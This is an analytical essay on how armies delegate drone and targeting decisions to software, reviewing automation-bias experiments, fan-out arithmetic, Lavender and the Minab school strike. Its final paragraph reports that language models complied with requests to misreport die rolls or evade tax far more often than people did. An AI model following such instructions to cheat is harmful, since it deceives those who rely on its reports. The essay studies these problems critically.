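Suppose the same person operates ten drones. While one drone flies alone for its 60 seconds, the operator has to attend to the other nine, which leaves 60/9, or about 6.7 seconds, for each. An operator who spends 20 seconds on each drone needs 180 seconds to attend to the other nine, so every drone flies alone for three times as long as it should.

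If each drone needs 20 seconds of an operator's attention at a time, one operator can handle ten drones only if each can fly alone for 180 seconds (180/20 + 1 = 10). An army that buys such drones is formally delegating decisions to them, because someone has to specify what a drone may do in those three minutes. If the drones can fly alone for only 60 seconds, the operator has 6.7 seconds for each. Perhaps the operator used the original 20 seconds to read the software's proposal, look at the vehicle and check what stood around it. In under seven seconds, the operator has time only to read the proposal and approve it.

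This is de facto delegation, which happens without anyone ordering it. The operator still approves every strike, as the rules require. The commander who raised the number of drones from four to ten made a staffing decision that also affected targeting, possibly without realising it. Looking at the farmhouse next to the launcher is probably the first step the operator skips, because the operator can approve the strike without it. Pressure that begins with steering can reach the fourth rung in this way.

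dev.ua's *Swarms of hundreds of drones, controlled by a single operator* reports that the Ukrainian lawmaker Roman Kostenko predicted one person could supervise hundreds of patrol drones as early as 2026. By the same arithmetic, an operator who gave each of 200 drones 20 seconds of attention in turn would leave each one to operate alone for about 66 minutes at a time.

### Why the real number is usually lower

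The formula leaves out the time a drone spends waiting for help while the operator is busy with another drone or hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time to the interaction time in the denominator. In the example above, a ten-second wait reduces the fan-out from four to three, since 60/(20 + 10) + 1 = 3.

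To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each group of three had a different level of automation. At the highest level, the software armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

Including the delays lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent. Most of the waiting (63 percent in the quieter sessions and 72 percent in the busier ones) happened because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention. Each group had only three people, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Still, even the veto system lost 36 percent of its predicted capacity, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on a person to object in time. Software that recommended changes to the schedule made matters worse, because operators fixated on perfecting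 the schedule and lost track of the drones.

Each drone may also need more of the operator's attention as the number of drones rises. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, write that a person with more robots spends longer working out which one needs help and remembering what it was doing. Their users also stepped in early because they did not trust the robots to solve small problems. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the operator believes it can, and finds that the older formulas overestimate how many robots one person can control. An army that wants more drones per person thus has a reason to encourage operators to trust the software, even if the software has not improved.

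*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* finds, through mathematical analysis and simulation, that the largest workable team equals or exceeds the estimate from the usual fan-out formula. The size depends largely on the order in which the robots get attention and how much their needs vary. With about 50 minutes of flying and an assumed five minutes of attention per strike, the formula gives 11 bombers per pilot, but Lasar's Group stops at five.

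### Operators do better with more automation, up to a point

Operators may welcome delegation because it makes their work easier. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Teammates Instead of Tools* with 41 people who each supervised four simulated reconnaissance drones. The drones photographed soldiers along possible convoy routes, and the participants labeled each soldier as friendly, neutral or enemy, then chose a route free of enemies. Each participant completed one five-minute mission at each of four levels of autonomy.

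| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Finds the soldier | Also suggests a label | Fills in the label; the person confirms or changes it | Labels and confirms; the person may change it afterwards |
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
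| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Performance, workload and stress were all significantly better at the two higher levels than at the two lower ones. The improvement came between advice and consent, although the software supplied the same information at both levels. At the advice level, participants read "Stryker thinks this is an ENEMY" and then had to choose a label, while at the consent level the label was already filled in. The suggestion alone didn't reduce workload or stress because participants still had to decide for themselves.

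At every level except manual, the software mislabelled two soldiers in each mission. Participants left the largest share of these errors uncorrected at the veto level, which Rebensky and colleagues attribute to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The researchers prefer the consent level for identifying targets, although overall scores at the consent and veto levels did not differ significantly. Some participants also disliked giving up control, and one commented, "I did not like the drone making the choices for me."

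A commander who looked only at the average scores would see no reason to choose consent over veto, and could miss that people were catching fewer of the machine's mistakes. But the experiment provides little evidence about lethal decisions. More than half the participants had never flown a drone, nobody fired a weapon, and the hardest judgement was whether a soldier was an enemy, which is on the second rung.

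### Fear that the enemy will delegate first

Euromaidan Press (2025) reports that Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has warned that the first side to make a breakthrough in military AI may gain an insurmountable advantage. The head of Ark Robotics, a Ukrainian firm developing software to coordinate thousands of machines, says success in the coming "total drone war" requires one pilot to control many drones. Drake also ends by urging the West to adapt "before our adversaries".

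The pressure to delegate decisions to machines resembles that of an arms race. An army must delegate to keep up if its enemy does, and can gain an advantage by delegating if its enemy doesn't. Both sides therefore delegate, even if both would prefer that neither did. A promise to hold back is hard to check, because a drone that asks for approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software.

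This argument assumes that delegation brings a military advantage, and the advantage varies by rung. Andrii Chulyk, head of the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, estimates that an FPV drone that finds and destroys its own target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000. A piloted night-vision FPV drone with software that locks on to the target costs about $700. The autonomous drone therefore costs about three to four times as much and pays off only where it replaces at least that many of the cheaper ones. Sine says it can replace up to ten in hard missions, but the company sells autonomy modules. Savanevskyi prefers to add the lock-on function to cheap existing drones, which he says makes them two to four times as effective. If he is right, an army can get much of the benefit by delegating only the steering.

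Competition favours whatever removes a delay, so it has no natural stopping point at any level of autonomy. Armies can respond to this pressure without a machine that can weigh civilian deaths, because leaving out that judgement saves the same time. A drone that attacks any tank it finds is faster than one that waits for a person or a machine to check a nearby farmhouse for civilians.

The evidence for this arms-race pressure consists mostly of statements by people who sell drones or equip armies. Ukraine tested target-selecting drones in Crimea after Russia's V2U appeared, as one would expect in an arms race. But jamming and the shortage of pilots could also explain that sequence.

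### Does each step make the next one easier?

All of these pressures could raise the machine's share to some level and then leave it there. The claim that people delegate "more and more" is stronger, because it requires that accepting one step of delegation makes the next more likely.

Staffing could be one reason the machine's share grows. A unit that has moved four of its five bomber pilots to other jobs needs four newly trained pilots to return to one pilot per drone. It may also have planned its operations around the larger number of flights.

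People may also change their idea of what counts as human control. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, argues that decades of building, testing and using automated features gradually reduced people's control over specific decisions to use force. In *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (2023), Bode traces the change to how armies design weapons, train crews and operate the systems, while diplomats still discuss autonomous weapons as a future problem. If crews have spent years approving engagements within seconds, that comes to count as human control, and the next weapon only has to meet the same standard. A summary of Bode's AutoNorms project on the EU research database CORDIS says that, under the emerging norm, a reduced human role is considered "appropriate" and "normal".

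*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) describes a similar process in drone swarms used for disaster response. An interface that puts certain alerts first shapes how operators do the job, and then shapes training and procedures. Operators may keep formal responsibility but lose the practical means to interrupt or disagree. Longo draws this framework from existing literature and does not measure how often the process occurs.

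Bode and Watts have the better historical evidence, since their catalogue covers systems from several decades. It shows delegation spreading within the second rung, to systems that shoot at aircraft and missiles. Mistakes there can be terrible, as when Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, but the catalogue does not show armies going on to let software judge surrenders or civilian deaths. It is also hard to tell from the catalogue how much of the spread came from armies lowering their standards and how much from their giving reliable machines more to do.

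*The Future of Military Virtue*, by the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013), warns that automated warfare could cause "moral deskilling", a loss of the skills that soldiers need to act well, even if a human stays on the loop. This would directly affect the upper rungs. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (Güneysu, 2026) explains that soldiers acquire many military virtues through repeated practice on the job. A supervisor who has only watched software choose targets lacks the practice of a pilot who has often held fire until a family left a courtyard, and may judge badly when the software hands back a difficult case. Full delegation would then look better by comparison.

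In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2014) holds that this outcome is not inevitable and that technology could also help people regain moral skills or develop better ones. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* takes the danger seriously but questions whether "deskilling" is the right concept for it. Pilots could also get more practice. A Lasar's Group pilot who no longer spends 50 minutes in transit may make more strike decisions in a night. Whether those decisions build moral skill or become routine would depend on how much time the pilot gets for each.

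### Armed forces that took decisions back

Control can also move back from machines to people. In Ukraine, the switch to fibre-optic drones returned control of the final approach to the pilot. The Royal Air Force's original Brimstone missile could search for armoured vehicles with its own radar after launch. The rules for British forces in Afghanistan required a person to choose the target, so the air force bought a version that could also follow a laser spot aimed by a person.

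Other limits come from the technology or from the people in charge of it. DevDroid, a Ukrainian maker of ground robots, lets them cross only short stretches without a radio link before the operator resumes control, because cratered dirt roads are too difficult for the autopilot. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, has called autonomous drones a "plague of the third millennium", according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal, but Ukraine is still developing them. Accidents can also prompt scrutiny. The European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* reports Bode's finding that friendly-fire shootdowns by air defence crews led more people to speak openly about how the systems worked.

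These cases show that a delegated decision does not always stay delegated. In the two clearest ones, the army either had another technology that worked or had a rule that left it no choice. Neither the technology nor the rule helps much with a shortage of pilots, since a cabled drone still needs one pilot for every flight.

### Has anyone followed the same operators over time?

None of the work above can show whether an operator who delegates easy decisions in the first month delegates harder ones in the twelfth. Rebensky and colleagues saw each participant for a single session of four short missions, and Cummings and Mitchell gave each participant two half-hour tests after training. Bode and Watts follow weapon systems over decades, not individuals. Vallor and Güneysu make philosophical arguments about what happens to soldiers over a career.

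If an operator rejects 10 percent of the software's proposals in January and 2 percent in June, the operator may have become careless, or the software may have improved. To tell which, researchers would have to insert known errors at a steady rate throughout the year and record how many the operator catches. They would also have to include hard cases, such as a soldier raising his hands or a family beside the target, because an operator could keep catching mislabelled tanks but stop checking for signs of surrender or nearby civilians.

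## Do operators still judge for themselves when a machine advises them?

Experiments suggest that whether operators judge for themselves depends largely on whether they can check the machine's advice. In one pair of experiments, people who had only their memory of a brief image usually deferred to a robot that disagreed with them, although its answers were random. In another study, trainee officers watched a possible gunman for about 20 seconds, and labels on the screen made no measurable difference to whether they fired.

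These experiments tested judgements of fact, such as whether a target was a friend or an enemy. Advice on moral trade-offs, such as how many civilian deaths a strike can justify, raises different problems, which the next section covers. In most of these cases, the adviser is a decision support system, software that recommends targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. Its advice may be a label next to a vehicle on the operator's screen or a list of targets for a whole campaign.

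### Too much trust and too little

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, can lead to errors of commission and omission. An operator makes an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, for example by attacking a "tank" when the picture shows a tractor. An operator makes an error of omission by failing to act because the software gave no prompt. For instance, an operator might not look for civilians near a launcher because the software usually flags them and this time it didn't.

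People defer to machines partly because accepting a ready-made answer saves effort. Dobos and colleagues also describe "moral buffering", in which people defer, often unconsciously, because they will feel less guilt if the decision turns out badly.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgement. If software identifies vehicles correctly 95 percent of the time and an operator does so 80 percent of the time, overruling the software on a hunch will usually make things worse.

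Researchers give people some wrong advice and count how often they follow it, because approval rates alone can't show whether operators have either problem.

### Why a machine's rare errors are hard to catch

A more reliable machine can make operators worse at catching its mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

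Operators probably come to defer to the software because checking its proposals almost always confirms them. If an operator reviews 50 proposals a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, the operator will see an error only about once every 20 working days.

More accurate software can do less harm even if operators check it less carefully. Suppose software makes 100 errors in 1,000 proposals and an alert operator catches 80, so 20 get through. A better version makes only ten errors, but the operator has stopped looking closely and catches just one, so nine get through. The better version would do more harm only if the share of errors the operator misses grew by a larger factor than the number of errors shrank. Here the number of errors fell by a factor of ten, while the share missed rose by a factor of 4.5, from 20 to 90 percent.

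An operator who habitually accepts the software's advice adds almost nothing to the decision, so an army that counts on human review as its safeguard no longer has one. The software's errors may also come in clusters. If the enemy changes its camouflage or a database goes out of date, software that was right for months can be wrong many times in a week, and the operator will be out of practice at noticing mistakes.

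### Advice about something people can no longer see

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people useless AI advice on a hard memory task. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or allies.

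A robot then gave its own opinion, which matched the participant's half the time, regardless of who was right. The participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had said in its introduction that it could be wrong. The participants did not learn during the task whether any answer was correct.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
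|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identification correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After a disagreement, the online participants' final answers were less accurate than a coin toss. Because the advice was random, a person who is right 72 percent of the time is also right in about 72 percent of the disagreements, so participants who gave way mostly swapped right answers for wrong ones.

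The lower accuracy figures cover only the half of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people kept their answer about 98 percent of the time, so their accuracy hardly changed. Averaged over all rounds, accuracy would have fallen to about 63 percent in the laboratory and 53 percent online.

Few people could tell the random robot from one that was right 90 percent of the time after only 12 rounds, especially without learning the correct answers. The more accurate robot would have disagreed with a typical laboratory participant in about four rounds, and the random robot disagreed in six. Holbrook and colleagues therefore seem a little unfair to the participants when they suggest that people might have been expected to work out that a robot which disagreed half the time was faulty.

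Participants still used some judgment of their own. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer had initially rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. People were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the robot's advice was less likely to persuade them to strike than to hold back.

The robot's humanlike appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people changed their identification in 67.9 percent of disagreements with an animated humanoid that used gestures and facial expressions, and in 65.1 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. The text box is much closer to what a drone operator sees.

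The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show whether people trusted the machine in particular or would have taken any second opinion. The participants were students and members of the public, and the researchers say the memory task they did does not resemble military target identification.

### Does knowing about AI help?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn compared human and AI advisers in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to use features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds to answer and the features were partly or fully hidden.

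In most rounds, an adviser then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was correct. People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The human analyst persuaded people more often than the AI when the advisers were well tested, but less often when they were still in testing. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a confident colleague.

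The main finding is that people with moderate knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice most often, 25 percent of the time. The rate was about 20 percent among those with the least knowledge and experience and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

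These rates count good and bad changes together, so they measure deference rather than error. A low rate could mean that people resisted bad advice or that they ignored good advice. The share of answer changes that corrected a mistake is more telling. Among people who had done poorly in practice, it rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background grew, so knowledge seems to have helped them tell good advice from bad. The evidence about real experts is thin, though, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants got both of the survey's AI quiz questions fully right.

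Skill at the task also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right.

### West Point cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for the fairly junior personnel who would identify aircraft. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

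The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did. The percentages are easy to misread because they have different denominators.

| | Cadets | Civilians | Share of which rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| The same, adjusted for group differences | 8.3% | 18.2% | Only easier rounds in which the AI was wrong |
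| "Algorithm aversion" | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent rates understate the problem because they include rounds where the advice is right, when nobody can follow wrong advice. The adjusted rates are about twice as high mainly because they leave those rounds out, which cuts the number of rounds by about half.

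Even the adjusted rates include rounds in which a participant had already chosen the wrong answer and the AI's advice matched it. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent. If each group did as well in the later rounds, wrong advice led cadets to abandon a right answer about 11 percent of the time and civilians about 35 percent. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

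The aversion figures are harder to interpret. The researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the AI should have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds. If cadets really rejected right advice in 229 rounds, they rejected nearly 90 percent of it. More likely, the 229 include rounds in which a cadet first chose the right answer, heard the AI agree and kept the answer. The paper counts advice as followed only when someone switches to it, so these cadets would seem to have rejected the AI's advice.

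If so, the 45 percent figure is weak evidence of distrust of AI, and the paper's finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups would come largely from its counting method. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

### Did training protect the cadets?

Kahn and colleagues think that military education, including lessons on AI, may explain the cadets' better results, but they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, which might explain the difference. Civilians averaged 52 percent in practice, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing can reasonably take advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive testing.

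The gap between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and AI background. But five yes-or-no rounds are a crude measure of skill, so some of the cadets' advantage could still come from being better at recognising aircraft.

The two groups also took the survey at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI mistakes familiar to many people. The researchers reply that the aircraft task hasn't changed and that most people's understanding of AI probably hasn't improved much. That may be true, but the study didn't survey any civilians in 2025 to check. The civilians came from nine countries, while the cadets all attended West Point, a selective American academy. Fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap.

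One result suggests that the cadets had better judgement as well as greater skill, because they paid attention to the only information they had about the adviser's reliability. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. The civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

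In this experiment, however, that information was useless, because both kinds of adviser were wrong about half the time. An officer who trusts systems that have passed their tests will be well served only if those tests resemble combat. The later section on rules and safeguards covers whether training works as a safeguard.

### When the object stays in view

The Australian experiments most closely resembled an operator's job. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in August and September 2024 (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). Each played a gunner controlling a remote weapon from a shelter, with orders to protect colleagues and to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

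The trainees watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. In each clip, a stranger appeared and pulled out a weapon, a camera or a phone. Some clips had labels imitating those of Athena AI, Australian software that marks and names objects on a screen. The labels were wrong in half of those clips. The first 54 trainees saw clear footage. When the labels seemed to have no effect, the researchers darkened and blurred the clips and tested another 27 trainees.

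Labels had no statistically significant effect in either round. With clear footage, trainees made the right decision 78.6 percent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 percent with none and 75.9 percent with wrong ones. With blurred footage, they did best with wrong labels, at 72.2 percent, compared with 69.4 percent with correct labels and 66.7 percent with none.

The 27 trainees in the second round made 324 decisions, 108 for each type of label, and the gap between wrong and correct labels was three decisions. That is too small to show that wrong labels help. With samples this small, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of ten percentage points in either direction.

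Trainees also had reasons to ignore the labels. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the AI after the first mistake they noticed. Dobos and colleagues add that people tend to prefer their own observations to second-hand information. In questionnaires, more trainees said the labels affected them when the footage was blurred, but their decisions didn't clearly show this.

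The scenes were harder to judge than the overall figures suggest. One of the cameras had an unusual shape. According to the researchers' statistical model, when the footage was clear, the stranger wore military clothing and the label was wrong, trainees decided correctly 94 percent of the time if he held a rifle and 32 percent if he held that camera. With blurred footage, the figures were 87 and 20 percent. In these conditions, trainees shot most of the men holding that camera, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that participants hesitated to pull the trigger.

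A reliable "camera" label might have saved many of those imaginary men. Since half the labels were wrong, trainees had good reason to disregard them, but they might also disregard better software after seeing it fail once or twice. They were no more cautious about their own eyesight. Most felt they had made the right decision even when they were wrong.

### Why the experiments disagree

Bad advice changed most answers in the robot experiments, some in the aircraft survey and apparently few or none in the Australian study. The accuracy of the advice doesn't explain the difference, because the advice was wrong about half the time in every study. Warnings don't explain it either, because Holbrook's robot had described itself as fallible and the Australian researchers had told trainees that labels could be wrong.

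The studies differ most in whether people could check the advice. Holbrook's participants were trying to remember a symbol they had seen for less than a second, and nothing on the screen showed who was right. The Australian trainees could keep watching the man's hands, so they could catch the software's mistakes. The aircraft survey falls in between. In the easier rounds people could compare the picture with a guide, but they had only seconds and many weren't good at it.

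The studies disagree partly because they recorded answers differently. Holbrook and colleagues recorded each person's answer before and after the machine disagreed, so they could see each change of mind. The Australian trainees gave only one answer per clip. If a wrong label had led one trainee to abandon a right decision and a correct label had led another to abandon a wrong one, the study would have recorded one wrong answer and one right one, without showing that either label had changed the answer.

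A drone operator whose aircraft is hovering above a parked truck on a clear day, with a steady picture and no hurry, works in conditions like those of the Australian test. An operator with a jammed video link, a target at 500 metres and nine other drones to look after is closer to Holbrook's participants. Such pressures lead armies to delegate more to software, and they also make its advice harder to check.

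Feedback also helps people judge how far to trust the software. A trainee who sees it mislabel a phone as a gun learns that it can be wrong, but an operator who strikes a vehicle may see only smoke and may never find out who was inside.

### Misplaced trust in war

In real cases, operators have trusted machines too little as well as too much. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do.

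The US Navy's investigation makes that label less certain. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. They may have misread the machine more than distrusted it, because they were expecting an attack.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews made the opposite mistake, shooting down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents and killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

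The crews' mistakes look like errors of commission, but if an army teaches its crews to go with the automated setting, a crew that does so is following procedure. Kahn and colleagues distinguish operator bias from following procedure because senior commanders, rather than operators, are at fault when procedures tell people to trust a machine more than it deserves. A general instruction to trust machines more, or less, would not have prevented both disasters, since more trust might have saved the airliner and less might have saved the three airmen.

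Whether operators judge for themselves is central to the dispute over Lavender, software that the Israeli army has used in Gaza to search databases for suspected fighters and recommend them as targets. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers said they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The army denied that the software chose targets and said analysts had to examine each one independently.

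Kahn and colleagues, relying on a later Washington Post report, think the account of reviews lasting seconds is probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, the reviewers did not show automation bias, but this wouldn't establish that they judged each case for themselves. If a commander accepts a 10 percent error rate, about 100 of every 1,000 names will be wrong unless someone catches the mistakes later. The Israeli army has not published the figures needed to settle the dispute, which are how many names reviewers rejected and how many errors they missed.

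### Maven and the school in Minab

The most serious recent case is the American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). A Tomahawk is a cruise missile rather than a drone, but the decision to strike involved the same kind of advice that drone commanders receive.

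American planners were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps staff choose targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials said it helped identify the most important targets and select weapons. In earlier use by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven let 20 people match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000, according to Kahn and colleagues. This leaves fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

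The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* describes how the site mistakenly remained in the main targeting database as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By about 2017, walls separated the school from the compound, and satellite images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted structures. An analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the targeting database.

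Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. If so, this was an error of omission, in which people took the lack of a warning from Maven to mean that the information was sound. Palantir says that finding flaws in intelligence isn't its responsibility and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

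Other checks had also weakened. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess the risk to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. The order for an overwhelming attack, with more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, left even less time for checks.

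This account needs some caution because the reports draw on one Bloomberg investigation, which cites unnamed officials describing a Pentagon inquiry that had not been released by late September. Sources in an earlier Semafor report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blamed people. The report points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old satellite images with new ones.

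The two accounts are compatible, since people left the wrong entry in the database and other people may have relied on software to find it. Neither account establishes whether planners without Maven would have caught the mistake. They would have had more time for each target, but the 2019 note would still have been in a different system.

The experiments above all gave people advice and observed whether they followed it, so none tested this kind of error, since the problem in Minab was a missing warning. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design couldn't measure errors of omission. To measure these, researchers would have to let people get used to software that flags problems, then leave out a warning and see who notices.

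After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It has reportedly found some already, and it could prevent another strike like Minab. But if it works well most of the time, planners will have even more reason to assume that an unflagged target is safe to strike.

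## Do people hand over the decisions that are morally hardest?

Some people hand over the hardest moral decisions, but most don't. In the closest test so far, *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), about 5,600 people across two studies could choose between helping one child and helping seven, or pass the choice on. People who called the choice very difficult passed it on more than twice as often as people who called it very easy. But in the larger study, 59 percent of those who found it very difficult decided for themselves.

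That experiment didn't involve soldiers or decisions about killing. Experiments with military cadets come closer to combat, but the cadets couldn't delegate decisions to a machine. They had to decide themselves after receiving its advice. The advice changed some of their choices, and cadets who acted as drone operators felt less responsible when a machine helped them.

### Why people might delegate a hard choice, or refuse to

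An officer who approves a strike that kills a family may feel guilty for years and face blame from others. Handing the decision to someone else can reduce both. Hüholt and Szech cite a 2012 study by Bartling and Fischbacher, in which some people preferred to delegate moral decisions to another person, and third parties then punished them less for selfish outcomes. People also exploit what economists call moral wiggle room, ambiguity that lets them act selfishly without seeing themselves as selfish. Delegating to an AI creates plenty of this ambiguity, because hardly anyone can tell how good a machine's moral judgement is. If people mainly want to escape guilt and blame, they should delegate more as decisions get morally harder.

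People may instead think that a machine shouldn't make moral choices because it can't feel compassion or guilt. They would then let software steer a drone and perhaps recognise a tank, but decide for themselves how many civilian deaths a strike can justify. In that case, people would delegate less as decisions get morally harder.

A decision can be hard because it's unclear what is right, as when an officer weighs four civilian lives against destroying a rocket launcher. It can also be hard because the right option is clear but means giving up something the person wants. Experiments on cheating and sharing money test how people handle this kind of temptation. Their results may apply to a commander who knows a strike is wrong and wants it anyway, but they are weaker evidence about a commander who doesn't know whether it is wrong.

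### Cheating through a machine

Researchers can study temptation by letting people earn more if they lie. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed participants ten die rolls in private and paid them one US cent for every point they reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

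The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine that reported for them. In a second study of 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. Honesty levels were nearly the same in both studies.

| Who reported the rolls | What the person specified | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Each result | About 95% |
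| A machine following rules | Which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | One of three sets of past reports, from fully honest to all sixes | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat with rules, people had to tell the machine explicitly to lie, for instance by reporting a two as a six. With the dial, they could ask for profit and leave the lying to the machine. People cheated about as much when they had to use the machine as when they chose to, so dishonest people choosing to delegate can't fully explain the drop in honesty.

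Köbis and colleagues had also predicted that more people would delegate if they could cheat without spelling out the lie. A vaguer way of giving instructions did lead people to ask for more cheating, but about half delegated whichever kind of machine they had. In later experiments, participants did the task themselves and also wrote instructions for human and machine agents. Afterwards, 74 percent said they would rather do the task themselves in future. These results don't suggest that people are eager to delegate to a machine when they are tempted to cheat, although the tasks were dull and the stakes low.

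Some settings on a drone could work like the dial. A commander who lowers the confidence the software needs before it attacks accepts more mistaken deaths without ordering any particular one. None of these experiments tested whether officers would use such settings to avoid stating what they are willing to accept.

The machines were also more likely than people to follow instructions to cheat. When participants asked for full cheating, human agents complied about 25 to 40 percent of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Language models complied about 95 percent of the time in the die-roll task and about 60 percent in a task about evading tax. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions was the most effective way to reduce the models' compliance. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

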